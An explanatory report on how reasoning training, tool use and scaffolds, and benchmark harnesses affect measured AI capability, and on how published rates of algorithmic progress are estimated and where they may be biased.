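Companies used little compute for reasoning training in the first reasoning models. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, a news report on an early analysis by Epoch AI, gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1. This was less than 1% of the compute used in the largest complete training runs at the time, which had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI used 10 times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as it had on o1 four months earlier. Epoch AI expected that, at this pace, reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest runs within about a year, after which it could grow only as fast as training compute in general.

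These figures aren't strictly comparable. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10²⁰ FLOP, thousands of times less than R1, but it relied heavily on training data that other models had generated. Companies also differ in whether they count fine-tuning as part of the stage.

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is an increase in training compute, even if the resulting model looks like the product of a new idea. The returns from scaling reinforcement learning may be poor. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, one for training and one for inference. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from around 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. From the slopes, he estimated that going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

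Epoch AI considers this evidence thin because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the charts have few points. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO as compute increased. That counts as an improvement in method because it gets more from the same amount of training, but outsiders comparing two commercial models can't tell whether a gain came from a better method or a larger run.

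#### Compute for longer answers

OpenAI's inference chart shows steady gains as o1 uses more compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares it with charts for brute-force sampling, in which a model simply answers the same problem repeatedly. Those charts also look nearly straight over the range where most of the improvement happens. Steady gains therefore don't require a good method, and OpenAI's chart can't show how much better o1 uses its tokens than an ordinary model making repeated attempts.

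In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the base model solved 76.2% of MATH-500 problems at least once in two attempts, and the same model solved 77.5% at the first attempt after training with GRPO. The corresponding figures were 38.5% and 39.6% on OlympiadBench, a harder test, and 11.4% and 10.8% on the 2025 AIME. Training therefore helped about as much as one additional attempt. However, using the additional attempt requires some way to pick out the correct answer, which is often unavailable outside mathematics and programming. The experiments also capped answers at a few thousand tokens, far fewer than commercial reasoning models use, so the comparison is weak evidence about very long chains.

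Token counts can also mislead when models are compared on different tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends measuring the cost of a task as a share of what a person would charge for it. Suppose one model does a $100 job for $5 of compute and its successor does a $1,000 job for $50. The successor uses ten times as much compute per task, but only because the task is larger, and the compute still costs 5% of what a person would charge. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, although its charts illustrate the idea with invented data. The objection doesn't affect Ord's calculation for Claude, where both models answered the same questions, but it does apply if his result is extended to agents that now take on longer jobs.

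The inference entry also needs a date, because the cost of reaching a given score falls quickly. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about 3 in those eight months. Across tasks, Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because developers distil long chains of thought into smaller models and train models to reason more concisely. A gain that depends on inference compute one year can therefore show up as an efficiency gain the next.

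## Tool use and scaffolding

A chain of thought comes entirely from the model, while tools and scaffolds add programs outside it. Tests score the model and those programs together, which makes it harder to tell how much of an improvement comes from the model.

### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text, so it can't operate a calculator directly. The scaffold puts a description of the calculator and the format for requests in the prompt. If a task requires 4,817 × 362, the model writes a request in that format. The scaffold detects the request, runs the multiplication and adds the result, 1,743,754, to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent repeats this loop many times, usually with commands, files and web pages instead of arithmetic.

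Besides passing on requests, a scaffold can make up for several things a bare model lacks, such as memory. Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that Davidson and colleagues describe, saves the code for actions and builds more complex actions from it. Reflexion, another early agent, makes better use of repeated attempts. After a failure, the model writes down what it could have done differently, and the scaffold adds those notes to the next prompt.

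Scaffolds can also check the model's work, for example by running its code against tests, or divide the work among copies of the model. In Triframe, a scaffold that METR uses, one copy gives strategic advice before every action, several others propose an action, and another group compares the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one.

### Early gains and their costs

Toolformer, from 2023, is a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as pre-training. Davidson and colleagues estimated its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) by looking for larger models that it beat:

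| Task | Larger model that Toolformer beat | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, mathematics and questions about time | GPT-3, with about 20 times the training compute | over 20 |
| Question answering | OPT-66B, with about 7 times the training compute | over 7 |
| Translation | none | 1 (no gain) |

The models come from different families with different training data, so they differ in more than compute. Some of the gain also comes from questions that training does little to help with. For example, a model without a calendar can't work out today's date, however much old text it was trained on.

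Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) needs no training but uses a lot of inference compute. It treats a problem as a tree of possible next steps. The model writes some code, the scaffold tests it, the model reflects on any failure, and the scaffold uses the results to choose which branch to explore next. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 prompted with a few examples. GPT-4 probably took about 10 times as much training compute, so the CEG is over 10, although neither model's exact training compute is known.

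To estimate the cost, Davidson and colleagues counted calls to the model. LATS tries 5 candidates at each of up to 8 levels, and each candidate takes one call to write and another to reflect on:

5 × 8 × 2 = 80 times the inference compute

They also calculated a CEG of about 400 on the question-answering test HotpotQA. LATS scored 71, and ReAct, a much simpler scaffold, scored 32. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had added 15 points for a tenfold increase in compute, so the 39-point difference corresponds to 10^(39/15), or about 400. They consider this figure very uncertain because the curve is based on only two models.

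### Narrow gains and missing ones

A CEG of 20 equals 1.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute, but Toolformer wasn't equivalent to a model trained with that much more compute. A calculator leaves the model itself unchanged, so it helps only on tasks that involve arithmetic. Extra pre-training improves the model's predictions across all the text it learns from, including translation, law and cookery. A forecaster who adds 1.3 OOMs to effective compute for Toolformer's tools would therefore predict better translation, where Davidson and colleagues found no significant gain.

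Some tools are much broader. A model that can run code has a calculator, a calendar and a way to test its own work, and a web browser helps with almost any factual question. But improvements to a scaffold can be narrow. In *Beyond Final Scores*, a 2026 study of agents on AI research and development tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 revised the Claude Code scaffold over four rounds, after inspecting another model's work on three tasks in optimising software systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new scaffold raised the average score by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same kind. It also raised the score of a different model, GPT-5.5, by 0.03. There was no clear gain on unrelated tasks.

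The compute-equivalent gain is undefined for many agent tasks, such as repairing files on a computer, because a model without tools can't attempt them however much training it has had. Most recent studies instead compare one model in several scaffolds and report the results in percentage points, not compute.

### One model in several scaffolds

Some of these comparisons find almost no benefit from a more elaborate scaffold. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the elaborate coding scaffolds that AI companies sell do better than METR's own simpler ones. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and reads the result. Claude Code came out ahead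 in 50.7% of the samples when METR resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's Triframe in only 14.5% of samples.

METR tested whether Claude Code needed more tokens by quadrupling its budget to 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed. The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to the commercial scaffolds, which companies design for use with a person who checks in. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply.

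*Beyond Final Scores* also found small differences between scaffolds. It ran three models in three scaffolds on 36 tasks and took the best of three attempts at each task. No model's score varied by more than 0.035 across scaffolds, and the models ranked in the same order in every scaffold. The average of the three attempts varied a little more, by up to 0.055, so the scaffold mainly affected how consistent a model was.

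Other studies found much larger effects. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office-style tasks in several languages, one model's success rate varied by less than 1 percentage point across four scaffolds, while another's varied by 22.5 points. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested three scaffolds on questions that require browsing and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between the best and worst scaffold, while GPT-5.5's differed by 6. The 28-point difference excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves it. The ReAct scaffold also had a different set of tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

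The most detailed comparison is by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*. They ran current models on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |
| The company's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2% | 55.6% |

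Claude leads by five tasks in OpenHands, and GPT leads by 30 points in PI. With one scored run per task, Claude's lead could be chance, but its drop of 17 tasks between OpenHands and PI is much harder to explain that way.

Li and colleagues read the records of the runs to find out why. In a subset they studied closely, the model started 180 of 192 responses to a failure, so the scaffolds rarely supplied the idea for a repair. But it often mattered whether the scaffold told the model that something had gone wrong. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck waiting for a final command that never finished. GPT usually set its own time limits, which helps explain why it did well with so little support. OpenHands stops a run after the same action fails repeatedly, and it ended 48 runs in which another model, Kimi K3, kept leaving out a required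 part of an editing command.

These details help reconcile the studies. The scaffolds METR compared all gave the model a working loop and usable tools, so the more elaborate ones had little to add. Large differences appear when a scaffold lacks something a particular model needs. Part of a 27-point spread may therefore be a loss from a poorly matched scaffold rather than a gain from the better one. A small spread doesn't mean scaffolding is worthless, since the models couldn't attempt these tasks without a scaffold.

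The baseline matters just as much for cost. In a 2026 analysis of public test results, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found cases where a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general-purpose one at about one-hundredth of the cost, a saving they compare to roughly two years of falling inference prices. They caution that their results depend on the single general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored 8 points lower. Some better scaffolds, unlike LATS, can therefore reduce inference compute.

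The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports software-repair scores for GPT-4o that range from 23.2% to 38.8% across scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a far more elaborate one. But the survey draws on results from different teams, and a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. Starace predicted before the experiment that the leading models would show smaller differences between scaffolds. The prediction failed, and on the harder questions the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds.

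### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, published two very different scores for the same model on the same day. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a conversation when it grows too long.

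| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The two harnesses differ by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 points at low effort.

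An earlier experiment by OpenAI helps to explain the gap. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, in the official harness of July. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

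The difference between Astra's scores therefore seems to measure mostly what the model loses when it can't consult its earlier reasoning. This explanation also fits an odd pattern in the Standard results, where Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort, possibly because it then did more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. Extra inference compute can't explain the gap, since the better scores cost less, and on games Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

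#### Who gets the credit

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents 99.9% simply as Astra's score. OpenAI has a reasonable case for this. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and condense long conversations, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex, so the Standard harness tests Astra under conditions it wasn't trained for. ARC Prize argues for 62.7% on the grounds that using the same interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep.

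The harness doesn't explain all of the higher score, since Sol reached only 38.3% with similar memory features. Replacing Sol with Astra adds about 55 points in the Standard harness (from 7.8% to 62.7%) and about 60 with the memory features. Adding those features raises Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by 36. These comparisons are rough because Sol's results with the features come from the public games and Astra's from a restricted set, but the change of model accounts for more of the improvement either way.

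Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison changes both the model and the harness, and the outlet admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. A forecaster measuring the rate of progress should compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness. The memory features were already available in July, so the increase from 62.7% to 99.9% shouldn't count as progress since then. It shows how far the Standard harness understates what Astra can do for a customer.

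ARC Prize originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard for a different reason. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the test, a harness with strategies written for these games would measure its designers' intelligence. The Provider Adapter contains no such strategies, so it largely avoids that problem. Strands Agents, which makes another scaffold, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% with its software, compared with an official 30.16%. This claim is harder to judge, and ARC Prize doesn't appear to have verified it. If the result held up on unseen games with a general-purpose scaffold, it would suggest that Opus 5 also loses most of its score because of the Standard harness.

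### When training takes over the scaffold's work

Memory features in a harness help only if the model knows how to use them, and companies now train models to do so. Planning and tool use have also moved partly from scaffolds into training. In 2023, AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into sub-tasks, put them in order and work through them. Reasoning training has since taught models to do much of this planning in their own chains of thought. Tool use began with scaffolds that explained the format in a prompt, and models now practise it during post-training.

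*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment, Orchard, that shows how closely training can tie a model to a scaffold. Researchers fine-tuned one model on recordings of work in a scaffold called mini-swe-agent and another on recordings from OpenHands. They tested both models in both scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The models solved 53.5–57.9% of the problems when the scaffold matched their training and 19.0–28.0% when it didn't. Fine-tuning had taught each model habits that were useful mainly in one scaffold.

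The second experiment, Polar, applied reinforcement learning to a small Qwen model in four scaffolds and tested each trained version in the scaffold it was trained in. The size of the gain from training depended on the scaffold. It was 22.6 points in Codex, 6.2 in PI, 4.8 in Claude Code and 0.6 in Qwen Code, which comes from the model's own developer. The gain in Qwen Code may have been so small because the developer had already trained the model for that scaffold.

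Forecasters can misread gains that move from scaffolding into training. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of tasks in a plain loop and 60% in a scaffold that makes it plan and check its work. A year later, the developer has trained the model to plan and check its work without the scaffold, and it solves 60% in both setups. In the forecaster's records, unhobbling has fallen from 20 points to zero and training has gained 20, although a user who already had the scaffold sees no improvement. The forecaster could wrongly conclude that developers have run out of ideas for scaffolds, when training has taken over an old one.

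The division of work can also change during a run. ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. A person designing a scaffold for that game might have supplied the same programs, but the harness's designers provided only a place to run them, so the model deserves most of the credit for the tools.

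Some developers now revise the scaffold during training. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) introduces a method that changes a coding agent's instructions, tools and automatic checks during reinforcement learning, as the model's weaknesses change. The method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning in OpenHands on all three benchmarks in the paper. The developer then has to decide which parts of the scaffold to keep in the deployed agent. Removing one of those parts and measuring the drop in performance would show how much the finished agent still depends on it, but not how much it contributed to training.

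## What the published rates of algorithmic progress include

Most forecasters take their yearly rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency from a published study. The studies' central estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Some of these rates include gains from RLHF and reasoning training and others don't, depending mainly on what the researchers measured. If they tested finished models on benchmarks, the rate includes gains from post-training, even if they counted only pre-training compute.

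### Lines and fitted equations

To estimate a rate of algorithmic progress from existing models, researchers need each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its ability. Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI describes two ways to combine these data.

The simpler way to estimate algorithmic progress is to track how much training compute models need to reach a fixed benchmark score. Researchers find the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, plot their compute against their release dates, and fit a line. The slope gives the yearly reduction in compute. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher compares two of Alibaba's models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on benchmarks with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about one-eleventh as much.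 At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 11^(12/7.5), or about 46, in a year.

This method assumes little about how ability depends on compute, but with so few models, one odd pair can produce an absurd rate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, and GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through them implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year. It's far more likely that the two companies were already using different methods.

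The other way is to fit an equation to all the models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simple one:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the amount that capability rises with compute, and *b* stands for the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by this factor:

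yearly saving = e^(Δ*b* / *k*)

The estimated Δ*b* of 0.297 and *k* of 0.168 give a roughly sixfold saving in compute each year. A fitted equation can use more of the data than a line can, but its results depend on its assumptions. The hardest part is estimating *k*, because companies increased compute and improved their methods in the same years. If the estimate of *k* is too low, the equation attributes too little of the improvement to compute and too much to better methods.

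### A rate for pre-training alone

In a 2024 study, Ho and colleagues produced the best-known estimate by fitting an equation to data on past models. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its number of weights and amount of training text. To represent better methods, they let the value of each weight and each piece of text grow exponentially over time. They collected more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, of which about 231 had enough information to use. They also compared around 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the error of models left out of the fit.

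The study's preferred estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a yearly saving of 2^(12/8.4), or 2.7 times, which people usually round to 3. The interval converts to a yearly saving of 1.8 to 6.3 times, which is probably the source of the "2 to 6 times" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Ho's later essay gives a much wider interval for the same study, 1.5 to 64 times, calculated from updated data.

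This rate contains no unhobbling because it covers only pre-training and measures only how well models predict text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection. It is therefore clearer what this rate includes than what any later rate includes, although it may partly reflect the growth of training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue in their study of where algorithmic progress comes from. Its main limitation is that the data end in 2023, before the first reasoning models.

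### Rates from finished models

Scher estimated how quickly developers catch up with an existing level of ability. He took models from 2023 to 2025, used Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute, and scored them with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score thresholds, he drew a trend line showing how the compute needed to reach that score changed over time. The median slope implied that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average using weights he chose himself gave a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60.

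The slopes varied widely with the score threshold. The compute needed to score at least 20 fell by a factor of about 9 a year, while the compute needed to score at least 25 fell by a factor of 210. For a score of 45, the factor was 30,000. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. Excluding the 45 threshold lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25 but hardly changes the median, so the median is the safer of Scher's two results. His overall estimate, which also draws on earlier studies, is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

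Ho's essay labels Scher's estimate "mostly pre-training", although Scher says it includes post-training. The two descriptions refer to different parts of the calculation. The benchmark scores come from finished models, so they include the effects of any RLHF and reasoning training, but the compute figures generally cover only pre-training. Scher thinks post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he analyzed, with exceptions such as Grok 4. The estimated rate therefore includes the gains from post-training but omits most of the compute used to produce them.

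#### One scale for many benchmarks

Models soon reach the top of any one benchmark, so Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. To do this, they jointly estimated the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model. They then related capability to training compute with the equation above.

Estimating *k* required models that differed in compute but not in method. The paper found three suitable families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The results depended heavily on the family. Llama gave savings of about 5 times a year, Llama 2 about 4, and Llama 3.1 about 20. Averaging *k* across the families produced the central estimate of 6, with a range from 1 to 50.

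They also tried several alternatives:

- Estimating *k* from all models with known compute gave 2.7 times a year, but this probably gives compute credit for better methods that arrived at the same time.
- Fitting compute and release date together in an ordinary regression gave 20 times a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40.
- Drawing lines through models of similar capability, much as Scher did, gave a median of 10, with individual results from 2 to 400.
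- Following the models with the best methods for their time, instead of the most capable ones, gave about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

They trust the lines less than their main method because each line is based on so few models. Scher objects that their main estimate of *k* comes from only 12 models, fewer than they used for the lines. His objection is fair, and the difference between the Llama families shows how much the estimate depends on those 12. But the lines are also based on too little data, so the range is more useful to a forecaster than any of the central figures.

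This rate also includes post-training gains. When a model had several results on a benchmark, Ho, Denain and colleagues kept the highest, and their scale includes reasoning models set to reason at length. o1 at high effort scores 2.28 and GPT-4o scores 1.77. That 0.51 gap equals about 1.7 years of their estimated algorithmic progress at fixed compute. Some of that gain comes from longer answers, so the scale also reflects inference compute. Custom scaffolds contribute less, because Ho, Denain and colleagues left out results from the many agent scaffolds built for SWE-bench Verified. Some other benchmarks still require a scaffold.

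A reasoning model can affect the estimated rate only if outsiders know its training compute. They don't know it for many leading commercial models, so those models appear on the capability scale but not in the calculation of algorithmic progress. Scher's lines omit o1 because he had no reliable figure for its compute. He suspects that o1 reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, with less compute. If he had used o1 as the starting point, later models would have shown a smaller reduction in compute.

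A third estimate comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who studied how METR's time horizons would grow if companies slowed their spending on compute. According to Ho's essay, their rate is 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40, and includes some gains from post-training. The 2024 study of pre-training also gives a rounded rate of 3 times a year, but the two rates don't include the same gains.

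### Whether reasoning training belongs in the rate

A commenter on Scher's post argued that the rate was too high because developers had increasingly tuned their models to do well on benchmarks, test questions had leaked into training data, and later models were more likely to have had reasoning training. Scher accepted the first two as limitations but questioned the third. He replied that reasoning training is a better method, so it belongs in the rate for the same reason that the arrival of the transformer would.

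The commenter answered that the rate was meant to show how the cost of a given benefit falls. Training compute had been a good stand-in for that cost, but it no longer is with reasoning models, because they can use much more compute on each answer. Scher had argued in the post that the cost of inference hardly matters for dangerous abilities, since it is small compared with what a determined attacker can spend. He cited a study in which a model developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The commenter replied that cost does matter for the most demanding work that people now pay models to do.

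The newer of the two Qwen models used less compute than the older one to run the Artificial Analysis index, but it cost customers more. It wrote about 60 million tokens, roughly 7 times as many as the older model's 8.5 million. But it uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, while the older model uses 72 billion, so its inference compute for the whole index was roughly a third of the older model's. The two models cost about the same per token, however, and Scher estimates that running the index cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

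Whether a rate should include reasoning training depends on what the rate is for. A regulator who sets limits on training compute needs to know how little training compute can produce a dangerous model, however long the model then thinks. For that purpose, Scher is right to include it. A forecaster who wants to know how fast training methods are improving should use a rate measured at equal inference compute, and Scher's is not.

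Scher and the commenter made similar predictions about training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that a year later, developers would be able to match its score of about 65 with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20 times less compute. The commenter predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 13 times less. They disagreed mainly about how much of such a reduction to call algorithmic progress.

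The commenter also objected to including models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for weaker methods with extra compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim that those models had driven the result. The broader objection still stands, because catching up with a model trained inefficiently is easier than catching up with one trained efficiently, and a single rate for both may not describe either.

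Scher distinguishes catching up with existing models from progress at the frontier, where developers have no better model to distil and don't know in advance that a goal is achievable. His figure of 16 to 60 therefore shouldn't be used as the growth rate of effective compute for the most capable models.

### A rate based on prices

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid the problem of unknown training compute by using the prices customers pay. They compiled the prices of running models on benchmarks and found that the price of a given score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers explain part of the fall. To remove the effect of competition, they used only open models, which any company can run. They then adjusted for hardware by dividing by the fall in its price, which left an improvement of about 3 times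 a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the figure as 3.22 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, based on scores on the science test GPQA Diamond. The paper notes that the figure relies on a few open models from April 2024 to November 2025.

This rate measures savings in inference compute, so it can't confirm or contradict the rate of 3 times a year for pre-training. It includes post-training gains because the scores come from finished models, but reasoning training raises the rate only if the better scores outweigh the extra compute used for longer answers. This is close to what the commenter asked for. However, the rate also counts a smaller model distilled from a larger one as progress, even if training the larger model was very expensive.

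The cost of running a benchmark can also rise while the price of a fixed score falls. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate that the price of running the most capable models on these benchmarks is increasing by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer.

### Why nobody has isolated post-training

The only yearly figure for post-training alone comes from Anthropic. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, the company estimates a threefold improvement per year in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic calls the estimate informal and doesn't explain it, and Ho doubts that the company meant it to be taken seriously. The guess comes from people with access to much better data than outsiders have, but readers can't tell which techniques it covers without seeing the calculation.

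Other researchers haven't produced a better figure because companies publish too little about post-training compute. Omitting that compute barely affects an estimate of the total. If post-training uses 10% as much compute as pre-training, the estimate is too low by a factor of only 1.1, which is negligible compared with the other errors. Splitting the total into stages is much harder than estimating it.

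Suppose a company keeps pre-training the same but increases post-training from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, and its model's scores rise. Post-training compute has grown tenfold and total compute by about 9%, but a dataset that records only pre-training would show a higher score for the same compute. A line through models of equal ability would show the gain as a saving in compute, and a fitted equation would add it to *b*, so in both cases the larger post-training run would look like a better method.

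An equation with a separate term for post-training compute could in principle distinguish unhobbling from algorithmic efficiency, but researchers would need to know how much compute was used to post-train many models. They would also need each model's scores from before post-training, which companies rarely publish for their best models.

Open models offer a partial way around this. Scher also compared the base versions of his two Qwen models, on a different set of benchmarks, and found that their scores were very close. Since the newer model used about 11 times less compute, much of the reduction in compute seems to have come before post-training. After post-training, with thinking switched on, the newer model was clearly better, so post-training contributed too. This is only one pair of models from one company, but the same comparison across many open families would provide more information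 about the two stages than any of the yearly rates.

Treating the 2024 study's 3 as pre-training and Scher's 16 as everything, then subtracting, does not isolate unhobbling, because the two studies cover different years, use different measures of ability and address different questions. Ho himself thinks that progress may simply have sped up since 2023.

### Hidden differences between laboratories

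Even an estimate for pre-training alone could be badly wrong. The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe. He also points out that companies choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

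His argument is easiest to follow for training data. Suppose the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data. Their models do well for both reasons, but the researcher can observe only the amount of data, not the quality of the methods. The fitted equation therefore overestimates the effect of data and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. If laboratories with better methods instead use less data to match their rivals, the equation underestimates the effect of data and overestimates the rate of progress.

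Economic reasoning can't settle which is more common, so Whitfill compares the fitted equation with experiments in which researchers changed the amount of data and kept the method fixed. The experiments gave an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of data on error, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. The rate of algorithmic progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high.

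This factor applies to the logarithm of the annual rate, so it doesn't turn 3 times a year into a third. The 2024 rate of 2.7 times a year has a natural logarithm of 0.99. If the whole rate were overstated ninefold, the true logarithm would be 0.11, or about 1.12 times a year, and almost all the measured progress would disappear.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations using the data sizes and dates from the 2024 study, with true progress set at 45% a year. The equation gave an estimate of only 16.5% a year when the correlation between better methods and more data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ, but they show that the bias could be large in either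 direction.

Whitfill thinks the problem affects almost every estimate based on existing models. Ho, Denain and colleagues reduce it by estimating *k* within families that share a method, so differences between laboratories can't distort that step. However, their estimate of *k* then depends on three families from one company. Whitfill prefers experiments that deliberately vary compute or methods, but these are expensive at the scale of current models.

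### The rates side by side

Ho acknowledges that Whitfill's objection could be devastating for his own study, and he calls the evidence as a whole shoddy. He still thinks software progress is probably several-fold a year, because different methods and individual cases both suggest it. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scores much higher than GPT-3 on the knowledge test MMLU with similar training compute, which suggests 2- to 5-fold progress a year. His best guess, which counts all training compute including post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

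The rate of 10 times a year is a judgement, not a calculation. Ho is uneasy about it because it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. He suspects that better data explains much of the gap.

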